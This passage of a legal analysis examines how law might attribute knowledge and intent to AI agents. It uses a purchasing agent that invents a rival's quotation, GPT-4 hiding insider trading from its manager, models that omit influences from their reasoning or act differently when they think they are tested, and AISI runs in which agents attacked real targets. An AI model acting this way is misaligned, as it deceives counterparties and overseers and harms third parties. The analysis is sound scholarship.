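O'Keefe and colleagues' last suggestion is to stop looking for a mental state. The *Model Penal Code* makes it a misdemeanour to make "a false or misleading written statement for the purpose of obtaining property" if the defendant knows that the statement is false or is reckless about it. Even if no AI agent can know anything or be reckless, it can still write such a statement, and they think public policy should be more concerned with preventing these statements than with whether the agent is to blame. Under their suggestion, an agent would follow this law if it never made false or misleading statements when trying to obtain someone else's property.

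They add that the agent would commit the offence only if a reasonable person, "with access to the same information and cognitive capabilities", would have expected the harm. They put an asterisk after the offence's name to distinguish this version from the one that applies to humans.

The laptop agent commits the starred offence. While trying to obtain laptops, it falsely told the supplier in writing that a rival was cheaper. A reasonable person with the company's records would have seen that no rival had quoted a lower price, and would have expected the supplier to lose money by believing that one had. The court can find this without deciding what the agent believed.

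Now suppose that the records did contain a lower quotation, but the rival had withdrawn it that morning without telling anyone. The agent's statement is just as false, so the agent would have broken a law that forbade the conduct alone. But it has not committed the starred offence, because a reasonable person with those records would have believed the quotation was genuine. The reasonable-person test therefore separates lies from honest mistakes, as the knowledge requirement does in the ordinary offence. It is an objective standard applied to the agent's information, much like the test Mance proposed in *Quoine*.

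Purpose also remains as a mental element. The *Code* requires that the defendant made the statement "for the purpose of obtaining property". O'Keefe and colleagues identify only knowledge and recklessness as missing, but they keep a version of the purpose requirement when they write of an agent "attempting" to obtain property. The requirement causes no trouble here, because the company had told the agent to buy laptops. It would matter more if an agent were writing both sales letters and short stories.

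The reference to cognitive capabilities could benefit a company that uses a worse agent, unless a separate rule required it to choose a reliable one. If an agent can remember every word of 10,000 pages, the imagined person can too, and would notice a withdrawn quotation in an old attachment. If the company has rented a cheap and forgetful agent, the imagined person is equally forgetful, so the agent is less likely to commit the offence.

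Removing the mental element is harder when intent is nearly all that makes an act wrong. Spoofing looks the same as lawful trading except that the trader intends to cancel the order. The reasonable person standard helps a little, since a court could ask whether a competent trader with the agent's data would have expected the order to mislead others. That test is close to the European rule on misleading signals. Attempted crimes are harder still, because a farmer and a bomb-maker may buy the same fertiliser, and if an agent places both orders, only the customers' purposes distinguish them.

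Rules that forbid too much would also make agents refuse lawful work. Developers already try to limit this problem, which they call overrefusal, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that requiring agents to obey every law, including the ban on jaywalking, may be too burdensome.

The missing mental state matters less when an agent is deciding what to do than when a court is judging it afterwards. The agent can leave out the false sentence without first examining its intentions. If the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the agent might predict what a court would decide, leaving out any chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Some evidence suggests that language models could apply a reasonableness test. The workshop proceedings describe a study that compared models' judgments of negligence with those of human jurors. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution was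 than to its cost and effectiveness. However, it is easier for an agent to agree with jurors about hypothetical cases than to give up a discount in a real negotiation.

### The imagined human in legislation

Legislators have mostly preferred a human-conduct test of whether an AI system's conduct would be unlawful if a human did the same. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes this as a way to avoid translating the whole legal system from human terms into machine ones. Kolt traces the approach to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which sets out a research field on designing AI systems to comply with the law.

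The bills differ in which wrongs they cover and in what follows from them.

| Measure | Status | Wrong the imagined human would have committed | Use of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" | Defines a "critical harm" |
| New York RAISE Act, original text | Enacted in 2025, replaced in 2026 | A crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" | Defines a "critical harm" |
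| California SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Defines a "catastrophic risk" |
| New York RAISE Act, amended text | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Defines a "catastrophic risk" |
| Rhode Island H 5224 | Introduced in 2025 | "negligence or any intentional tort or crime" | Makes the developer strictly liable |

New York's amendment brought its law closer to California's. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The table follows Kolt, who quotes the same four crimes from both states' laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) leaves extortion out of its summary of the final version.

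None of these texts specifies what the imagined human was thinking. This is a serious omission, because a traveller who takes someone else's suitcase by mistake is not a thief, even though a thief would have done the same thing. If the imagined human has the same state of mind as the AI system, the court still has to work out what that state of mind was, so the comparison doesn't help. If the imagined human has whatever guilty state of mind the crime requires, then taking the wrong suitcase by mistake would always count as theft, and causing a fatal accident would always count as murder.

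The most sensible reading is that the imagined human has the system's information, and that the court infers from the conduct what such a person must have known and wanted. This comes close to the starred offence. The problem was especially visible in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which referred to crimes that require a mental element, presumably to leave out strict liability offences. It remains in SB 53, which names the crimes. According to the California Assembly's analysis, theft in that bill includes "theft by false pretense", and a person commits that crime only if he knows that the pretence is false.

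The omission matters little in practice in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because their definitions mainly determine which dangers a developer must assess and report. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer can take precautions against killings and very large frauds without deciding what mental state to attribute to its model. For cyberattacks, neither law compares the model to a hypothetical human.

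Rhode Island's bill is different because its test would decide who wins a lawsuit. A developer would be liable for certain harms to third parties if its model did something that would satisfy the elements of a tort or crime if done by "an adult human of sound mind". This phrase excludes children and people with severe mental illness but doesn't specify what the adult knew. For the invented quotation, a court could imagine an adult who had the company's records in front of him, and so would have known it was untrue when he wrote that a rival was cheaper. The human equivalent of ChatGPT accusing Mark Walters of embezzlement is much harder to imagine. Even if the real court filing was in the training data, a person who had read that much text might well have forgotten it.

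O'Keefe sees some advantages in the human-conduct test, which requires no new legal category and matches how people already talk when they accuse a chatbot of infringing copyright. Lawyers can likewise discuss whether a king acted unlawfully even if nobody can prosecute him. But O'Keefe prefers to give agents actual duties, mainly because they may soon act in ways that no human could. They may hold hundreds of conversations at once, copy themselves or erase their own memories, and jurors would struggle to imagine a person doing the same. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to the starred offence, in which jurors have to imagine a reasonable person with the agent's capabilities.

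The test also cannot apply to a law written only for AI agents, since no human could break it. And employers' liability for what an employee does requires the employee to have committed a wrong, which an agent without duties cannot do. Legislators could fill both gaps without creating legal actors. To make agents disclose that they are not human, for example, they could forbid companies to deploy agents that conceal it. They could also make companies liable for anything their agents do that would be a tort if an employee did it. O'Keefe concedes that the test could work for employers' liability and argues only that actual duties would make this extra change unnecessary.

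### The developers' own rules

Developers have written rules on lawful conduct without waiting for legislation. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to comply with applicable laws and to avoid "directly taking illegal actions" (quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues). Since the law imposes no duties on a model, "illegal actions" presumably means actions that would be illegal for a person, or that would put the user or OpenAI in breach of the law.

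Anthropic has relied less on a rule about law. In 2023 it taught Claude to prefer whichever response was "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". A model can make that comparison without deciding whether anything is a crime. Kolt points out that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 does not include compliance with the law among its "hard constraints", and suggests that lawmakers could require developers to steer their models towards legal compliance more explicitly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that in principle every model's constitution could be required to begin with the same overriding section. Kolt thinks the law could be that section.

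However, a written rule is only a target for training. Anthropic had included fraud among the things Claude should avoid, but Claude Opus 5 still fabricated competitors' quotes in Andon Labs' business simulation. Kolt reports that telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour, so the laptop company might have reduced the risk by adding one such sentence to its instructions.

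The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from 2024, tried to describe the tendency that such rules are meant to prevent. It would have required developers of models with systemic risk to consider a propensity called "lawlessness", which meant acting "without reasonable regard" to the duties that the law would impose on "similarly situated persons", or to other people's legally protected interests. This wording is better than that of the American bills in one respect, because a person in the agent's position presumably has the agent's information. The draft also dealt with a tendency, which a developer can measure over many trials, and "reasonable regard" does not require proof of what a model intended on a particular occasion.

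### Shielding companies and protecting agents

Some participants at the workshop feared that treating agents as actors would distract attention from the companies that make them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that these companies are creating and directing a new kind of actor, and that describing this accurately makes the companies' responsibility clearer. Their proposal leaves existing liability in place, and California's AB 316 would still prevent a company from blaming its system's autonomy.

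If an agent passed an official test of obedience to law before deployment and then swindled someone, its developer would have a strong argument that it had taken reasonable care. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites research in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour to pass. The result could be a system that rewards "the simulation, rather than the substance, of lawful behaviour".

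An agent without property also cannot pay damages. Hernandez Delgado suggests borrowing from Spanish law, under which claimants can sue some bodies that are not legal persons, such as investment funds and communities of property owners. These bodies have their own assets and tax numbers. An AI agent could similarly have a fund of prepaid computing time or part of its revenue, from which a court could take compensation. This would help victims if the company remained liable too, but it would shield the company if victims could claim only against the fund. The Spanish examples also do not show how to establish an AI agent's mental state, because an investment fund has human managers whose knowledge and intentions a court can examine.

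Other participants thought the proposal gave agents too few rights. To decide fairly whether an agent had violated a duty, a court might have to give it a lawyer, an appeal and the right to raise defences. The workshop's report accepts that this "seems correct", but says agents could have far fewer rights than people. They probably need even fewer if penalties fall only on people. The laptop company would have good reason to argue that its agent had made an honest mistake, and the company already has the right to a lawyer and an appeal. An agent would need its own rights mainly if a court could do something to it that its owner did not mind.

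### Which copy had the duty

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out several small, cheap agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of the assistant that approved the connection.

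Arbel and colleagues distinguish between "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action with a human principal, and "thick" identification, which sorts AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law needs both because it must sometimes penalise an agent directly, just as it punishes a shop worker who commits murder and not only the shop. But a penalty deters only if it affects the right agent. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never change Betty's behaviour.

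Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and every action on its behalf would need a secure digital certificate that could be traced to the owners. Because agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, the agents in charge would have good reason to keep out others with different goals. Arbel and colleagues predict that badly run A-corps would fail and that the survivors would behave like single agents, careful to avoid fines. Nobody has tested this economic prediction on real A-corps. Kolt doubts more generally that sanctions will deter AI agents, whose motivations may differ markedly from those of people and companies.

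Law-following AI depends less on identifying each agent, because O'Keefe and colleagues want designers to build in obedience rather than rely on the fear of punishment. If a model tends to lie, its copies probably do too, and a regulator can act against the developer without knowing which copy wrote a given message.

The same problem arises when a rule depends on what an agent knew. Suppose the laptop company's agent divides its work between two copies. One copy reads all the quotations and reports only that the current offer is too high. The other negotiates without seeing the quotations and falsely tells the supplier that a rival is cheaper. If each copy is a separate legal actor that knows only what it received, neither knowingly lied. Even the starred offence might not apply, because a reasonable person told only that the offer was too high might have assumed that somebody else had made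 a better one.

A court could add together what the two copies knew, as the jury could with the employees in *Bank of New England*. This is easier to defend for copies of one model doing one task for one company, since the company could have had them share what they read. But the court would then be examining the knowledge of the company's whole purchasing system, as Bant would have advised, and would not need to treat either copy as a legal actor.

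## Tests for intent and knowledge in AI systems

A court has to establish what an agent knew and intended, whether it treats the laptop company's two copies as one agent or two. O'Keefe and colleagues list several ways to do this without choosing one. The jury that convicted Michael Coscia could rely on testimony from his programmer about what Coscia had asked for. A court with no such witness, or a developer checking an agent before release, needs a method that other people can repeat with the same result. Some of the methods researchers have proposed define intent precisely, and others look for signs of it in what an agent does, writes or computes.

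### Four legal kinds of intent

In 2022 Hal Ashton published definitions of intent for algorithms that teach themselves how to behave, whose intentions can't simply be inferred from the programmer's. He drew on criminal law, mainly English, and distinguished direct, means-end, oblique and ulterior intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses Ashton's criteria to check its own definition of intent.

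An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees by its own estimate that its action could cause it, and aims at it. Because "aims" is nearly as unclear as "intends", Ashton offers a test. The agent aimed at the result if it would have chosen a different action had this one been unable to produce that result. The result need not be likely. A sniper who fires from so far away that he has a one in a hundred chance of hitting his target still intends to kill.

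Under means-end intent, an agent that directly intends a final result also intends any earlier result that its actions must cause first. The purchasing agent that invents a rival's quotation gets its discount only if the supplier believes the quotation, so on this definition, if it intends the discount, it also intends the false belief. This helps in a fraud case, because nobody has to show that the agent valued deception for its own sake.

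Oblique intent covers side effects. If a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the plane, he obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if he has nothing against them, because he is almost certain that they will die if his plan works. Ashton makes an exception where the agent was trying to prevent the side effect. A robot surgeon that operates on a dying patient because surgery is his only hope does not obliquely intend his death, even if the patient will almost certainly die. Oblique intent is a little wider than the *Model Penal Code*'s "knowingly" because the side effect only has to be practically certain if the plan succeeds. If the bomb has only a one in ten chance of going off, the deaths are not practically certain, but Ashton still counts them as obliquely intended.

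Ulterior intent concerns something the agent will do later. The agent has it now if it can foresee a situation in which it would act intending to cause some result, and it is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. Spoofing requires ulterior intent because, when placing the order, the trader must already intend to cancel it.

Byrd's trading agent, which learned to spoof by trial and error, arguably meets the commitment requirement once its training has stopped, since a program that no longer changes will respond to the same situation in the same way. The foresight requirement is harder to meet, because the agent stores an estimate of how much each action is worth but has no model of what will happen next. It places the large order because such orders have been profitable, without predicting the cancellation that makes them profitable. Ashton suggests that a court might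 examine such an agent together with the simulator that trained it, which does model the consequences. That would supply the missing foresight, but the foresight would belong to the agent and the simulator jointly, and it is not clear that Congress meant this by "intent".

### Intent as a reason for acting

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, put the idea behind Ashton's test of aim into mathematics. Their agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities for the different ways the world might work, and it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. Suppose it chose action *a*. Let REF(*a*) be the set of other actions with which to compare *a*, and let EU stand for expected utility, the average utility weighted by the agent's probabilities. The agent acted in order to affect a set of outcomes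 *O* if

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it), for a′ in REF(a),

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the same condition. In words, once somebody guarantees those outcomes, the agent has no further reason to prefer *a*. A second definition then picks out the particular result the agent intended, which must be the best for the agent among the results it thought possible.

Suppose that in the laptop negotiation the discount is worth 10 points to the agent, and the effort of making up a quotation takes away 1 point. Lying always produces the discount and honesty never does, so lying is worth 9 points and honesty 0. If the supplier were going to give the discount anyway, honesty would be worth 10 points and the agent would prefer it to lying. The agent therefore lied in order to affect the discount. It also lied in order to affect the supplier's belief about a cheaper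 rival, because if the supplier were going to hold that false belief anyway, the agent could write an honest message and collect its 10 points. Suppose also that the supplier's salesman loses his commission when he gives a discount. If only that loss were guaranteed, honesty would still be worth 0 and the agent would still lie, so the lost commission was a side effect.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, what an agent intended depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He intended both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model, and in court each side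 would argue for the comparison that helped its case.

Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition and repair a fault in it. They imagine a video service whose algorithm scores a point whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its best possible result, though it can't cause this to happen. Under the second definition, the algorithm counts as intending the user to keep watching only in the cases where he has fallen asleep. Ward and colleagues hold outcomes fixed in some circumstances but not others, so that the algorithm intends the watching when its choice of an addictive video caused it, but not when the user was asleep. They also prove that, under their definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its decision affects.

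Belief matters in another of their examples, an old one in philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he did not intend to kill him in that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

Neither causal account counts side effects as intended. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and knows the fire will destroy Alice's car. On their definition, he did not intend to destroy the car. Tort law treats him as having intended it, since he knew the result was substantially certain, and the *Model Penal Code* would say he destroyed it knowingly. A developer who tested an agent only for intent in Ward's sense could therefore approve one that knowingly ruins other people's property while pursuing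 its goal. A test for Ashton's oblique intent would catch this, but the developer would also have to find out which side effects the agent was almost certain it would cause.

### Changing the situation and watching the agent

Nobody can directly inspect the beliefs and utilities in these formulas when the agent is a neural network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, the outcome was one of the agent's reasons for its original behaviour. They prove that the test matches the original definition if the agent always responds optimally to changed circumstances and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. At best, real systems roughly meet these conditions.

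The method works well on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. Earlier researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it. On an ordinary level the two agents would look much the same, and a court could not have worked out from records of their past games which one was trying to get the coin.

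Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it began hinting about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but went on hinting when the user mentioned an apple. These were single demonstrations, so they do not show how often GPT-4 behaves this way. Another demonstration was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some dangerous instructions from French, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to carry them out. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user's remark named their subject, or the remark may have changed how it weighed helping the user against avoiding harm. Adding a sentence to a prompt to guarantee an outcome may also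 change what the model recognises or how it weighs its goals.

In the example of the invented quotation, an expert could tell the purchasing agent that the supplier has already agreed to the discount and see whether it still mentions a cheaper rival. If it stops, that is evidence that it made the claim to get the discount. But an agent that believed there was a cheaper rival would also stop, because it would no longer have a reason to mention it. The test therefore shows the purpose of the statement but not whether the agent knew it was false, which is the part of fraud that has caused the most difficulty.

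### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how close an agent came to doing everything it could to bring an event about. They need a model of the situation that lists every state the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. A program then calculates the chance of the event under the agent's actual way of behaving, P, and the lowest and highest chances that any other way of behaving would have given, P_min and P_max. The intention quotient is

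ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

If the agent could have made the chance of a collision as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and its actual driving made it 0.8, the quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.875. They call the denominator the scope of agency. When it is small, the agent could hardly affect the result, and the quotient means little.

Their main example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They treated a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided the scope of agency was at least 0.5. Along the car's actual path, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency was only 0.18, because the car could do little to avoid the collision on that road. They therefore varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck blocked the view. Averaged over 21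 versions of the scene, the quotient rose to about 0.84 and the scope of agency to about 0.5, and they took this as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. A second car had a quotient of 0.14. A third car's quotient settled at around 0.53, and the result was still undecided after a hundred versions.

Accident investigators could benefit from varying the scene whatever they think about intent, but the conclusion about intent is much weaker. A car rushing a patient to hospital may drive in a way that makes a collision nearly as likely as it could be, and score 0.875, although hitting someone would defeat its purpose. The quotient measures how far the agent's behaviour favoured an event, which the agent may never have wanted. An agent can also score highly out of ignorance, because the calculation uses the full model of the street, including a pedestrian whom the car could not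 see behind the truck. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they do not know the agent's beliefs and therefore claim only incomplete evidence of intentional behaviour.

The quotient can also miss real intent. Ashton's distant sniper takes the best shot available and scores 1, but his scope of agency is 0.01, far below the threshold, so the method reaches no conclusion about him. Another example is a purchasing agent that invented quotations in forty of its last hundred negotiations. It could have done so every time or never, so its quotient for making a false claim is 0.4, which falls between the two thresholds. Because this figure is an average over all hundred negotiations, it is weak evidence of what the agent was doing in any one of them. The agent may have lied deliberately all forty times, whenever a lie looked likely to help.

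### What a model writes about its reasons

Language models differ from the agents in these simulations because they often write out reasoning before they act. An early experiment made such reasoning look like ideal evidence. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 played a trader at an invented firm that badly needed profits. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, although its manager had made clear that the firm disapproved of insider trading. It usually bought the shares, and then usually told the manager that it had relied on market information. In its private notes, which would be strong evidence against a human trader, it wrote that the tip was inside information and that it would not admit having used it.

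But a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint added to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such influences more or less often, but the experiment gives good reason to think that the company proves very little by showing that the purchasing agent's reasoning contains nothing about deceiving the supplier. An explicit admission there would still be strong evidence against the agent.

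In cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude reached real systems. SecurityWeek reports that in one incident, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems it was attacking as part of the authorised exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. When asked afterwards, the model consistently said that it had believed its actions were sanctioned.

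The defendant in *Morissette* raised a similar defence, saying he thought the Air Force had abandoned the bomb casings he took. Claude's defence has better support than most, since the people running the test had told it something false. Its later answers add little, because a model that reads the record of an earlier session and explains its conduct is interpreting evidence, as a juror would, and "I thought it was allowed" is the obvious interpretation. The 1% also matters more than its size suggests. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a person who considers even once that the house he is about to demolish may be occupied has been aware of that risk. Anthropic was less worried by this incident than by the other three, largely because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task when it realised that it could not reach its target. That conduct deserves more weight as evidence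 than the model's own account.

### Reading beliefs from internal activity

Researchers can also try to detect deception from a model's internal calculations instead of from what it writes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose internal calculations anyone can examine. They used probes, which are simple statistical formulas that compute a score from the numbers inside the model as it processes text. They trained the probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on more realistic cases, including the insider-trading scenario. Given a randomly chosen honest response and a randomly chosen deceptive one, the probe scored the deceptive one higher between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary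 chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence against deception.

The value of those figures as evidence depends on whether the probe is used to search for lies or to test a message already known to be false. Suppose a company runs such a probe on 10,000 messages, ten of which are lies. It will catch nearly all ten and wrongly flag about a hundred honest messages, so about ten in eleven flagged messages will be honest. A lawsuit over the laptop quotation starts from a better position, because everybody already agrees that the message was false, and the only question is whether it was a lie or an honest mistake. But the 1% error rate comes from ordinary chats. The court needs the rate at which the probe flags false statements made in good faith, for example by an agent relying on a quotation that the rival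 has just withdrawn. If the probe responds to falsehood in general, or to the pressured tone of a negotiation, it will flag honest mistakes too.

An expert could measure this for the agent in question by giving it outdated records, so that it makes false claims honestly, and comparing the scores for those claims with the scores for deliberate lies. The expert would need access to the model's internal numbers. A company that rents its agent from a developer usually does not have that access, and the supplier certainly does not.

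### An agent told that its target was real

An evaluation in July 2026 showed how hard it is to establish what an AI agent knew. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents when one of them attacked a real open-source software project. AISI ended the evaluation and reviewed all 122 runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that agents tried unsanctioned attacks on real people and organisations 19 times, and that Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. At that stage AISI could not say with confidence when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

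In October, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had done this. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When they asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

Under one rule that O'Keefe and colleagues consider, an agent knows any information it received while in use. This rule supports the conclusion that Mythos 5 knowingly harmed a real person, but only on the point of the target's identity, because the model received a sentence saying that the person was real. The model may not have believed that sentence, though, since a model in a test has some reason to doubt what its instructions say about the world. Claude's other incidents arose because a statement of this kind in its instructions was false.

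The separate answers do not settle the matter either. They show that the model could recognise an attack of this kind as harmful when asked, but not that it made that judgement during the attack, just as a driver who can recite the speed limit may not have been thinking about it when he broke it. Whether a described attack would be harmful is also a different question from whether the target in the present case is real. The model might have been right that such an attack would be harmful but wrong about whether this target was real.

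The unchanged attack rate has at least two explanations. Mythos 5 may not have believed what it was told, or it may have believed it and given it no weight. The law treats these very differently. Morissette was innocent if he honestly believed that the Air Force had abandoned the casings, but he was a thief if he believed that it still wanted them and he did not care. Ward's behavioural test cannot distinguish the two explanations, because it identifies the reasons that affect an agent's behaviour, and under both explanations whether the victim was real did not affect what Mythos 5 did.

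A different experiment might show whether the agent believed the target was real. The testers could give it a choice that depends on whether the target is real but has nothing to do with harm, such as a choice between two harmless diagnostic tools, one of which works only on simulated systems. An agent that picked the tool for real systems and then attacked would have shown that it believed the target was real. An agent that picked the other tool before attacking would have a much better claim to ignorance, although a court might still ask why it ignored a plain warning.

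AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but more often said that they were being tested. The lower rate may not reflect more concern for real people, because a model that behaves well when it believes it is being watched might act differently if it believed that the victim was real and nobody was watching.

### Design tests, civil claims and prosecutions

Developers can use all of these methods now. A false alarm creates some extra work for them but sends nobody to prison. They have the model and can rerun it thousands of times. They can also reject an agent that lies when lying is to its advantage, without first deciding what a belief is. Developers can learn from the AISI replay that a plain statement about a real victim is not a sufficient safeguard, whether Mythos 5 disbelieved the warning or ignored it.

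Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a standard score for intentionality in AI systems. Evaluators would rate a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting tasks without being asked), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan over time) and coherence. The average would place the system on one of five levels, with the highest starting at 3.6. Higher levels would call for closer supervision. Their only worked example is a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts and scores about 3.0. They put it on the second-highest level, where a lawyer might have to approve important clauses. They say the score has not yet been validated and warn that systems could behave differently when under evaluation.

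The score measures how capable a system is of pursuing goals, so it could help a company decide how much freedom to give an agent. It cannot establish what an agent intended in a particular case, since a highly capable agent can make an honest mistake. Because the score is a simple average, a system with full marks for everything except foresight, where it scores 0, still averages 3.2 and lands on the second-highest level, although an agent that foresees nothing could not intend a result under any of Ashton's definitions. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that developers could lower a system's score by reducing its foresight, by limiting how far ahead it plans. That might make the system less able to carry out an elaborate fraud, but it might also leave it just as likely to make up a quotation and less able to foresee that the supplier will lose money.

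Civil claims require more, because someone will have to pay, but a claimant usually only has to show that something is more likely than not. An expert in the laptop case could combine several tests. She could give the agent the company's records and ask it for the lowest quotation, run the negotiation a hundred times, and then run it again with the discount already agreed. Suppose the agent named the lowest quotation correctly in 98 of 100 trials, invented a lower one in 40 of 100 negotiations, and almost never did so once the discount was certain. The results have different weaknesses, but the first makes an honest mistake unlikely and the last explains why the agent made the claim. A judge could reasonably find that the agent had the information, used it and lied to get the discount, at least if functional knowledge is enough. These tests require a working copy of the agent, and courts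 should be suspicious of a company that deleted its copy after the supplier complained. The judge would also need a rule that treats the agent's knowledge as the company's.

The same evidence should not convict anyone of a crime that requires intent or knowledge. The results of the formal tests can reverse depending on choices that no legislature has made, such as which actions to compare or what threshold to set for a quotient. Nobody has established error rates for the situations that would come to trial. People also disagree about what the tests would have to find. In the 2025 workshop poll that Lawfare describes, participants leaned towards interpretivism for AI but split evenly about human minds. An interpretivist can accept a pattern of behaviour as intent, whereas a realist will ask whether an actual mental state produced it. Criminal statutes written for people don't resolve this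 disagreement, and a defendant should get the benefit of that doubt.

The defendant would be a person or a company, and proving that an agent meant to deceive does not prove that its owner did. The tests are more useful to a prosecutor as evidence of what people knew, for example if the purchasing manager had read a report that the agent invented price quotes during testing and then deployed it unchanged.
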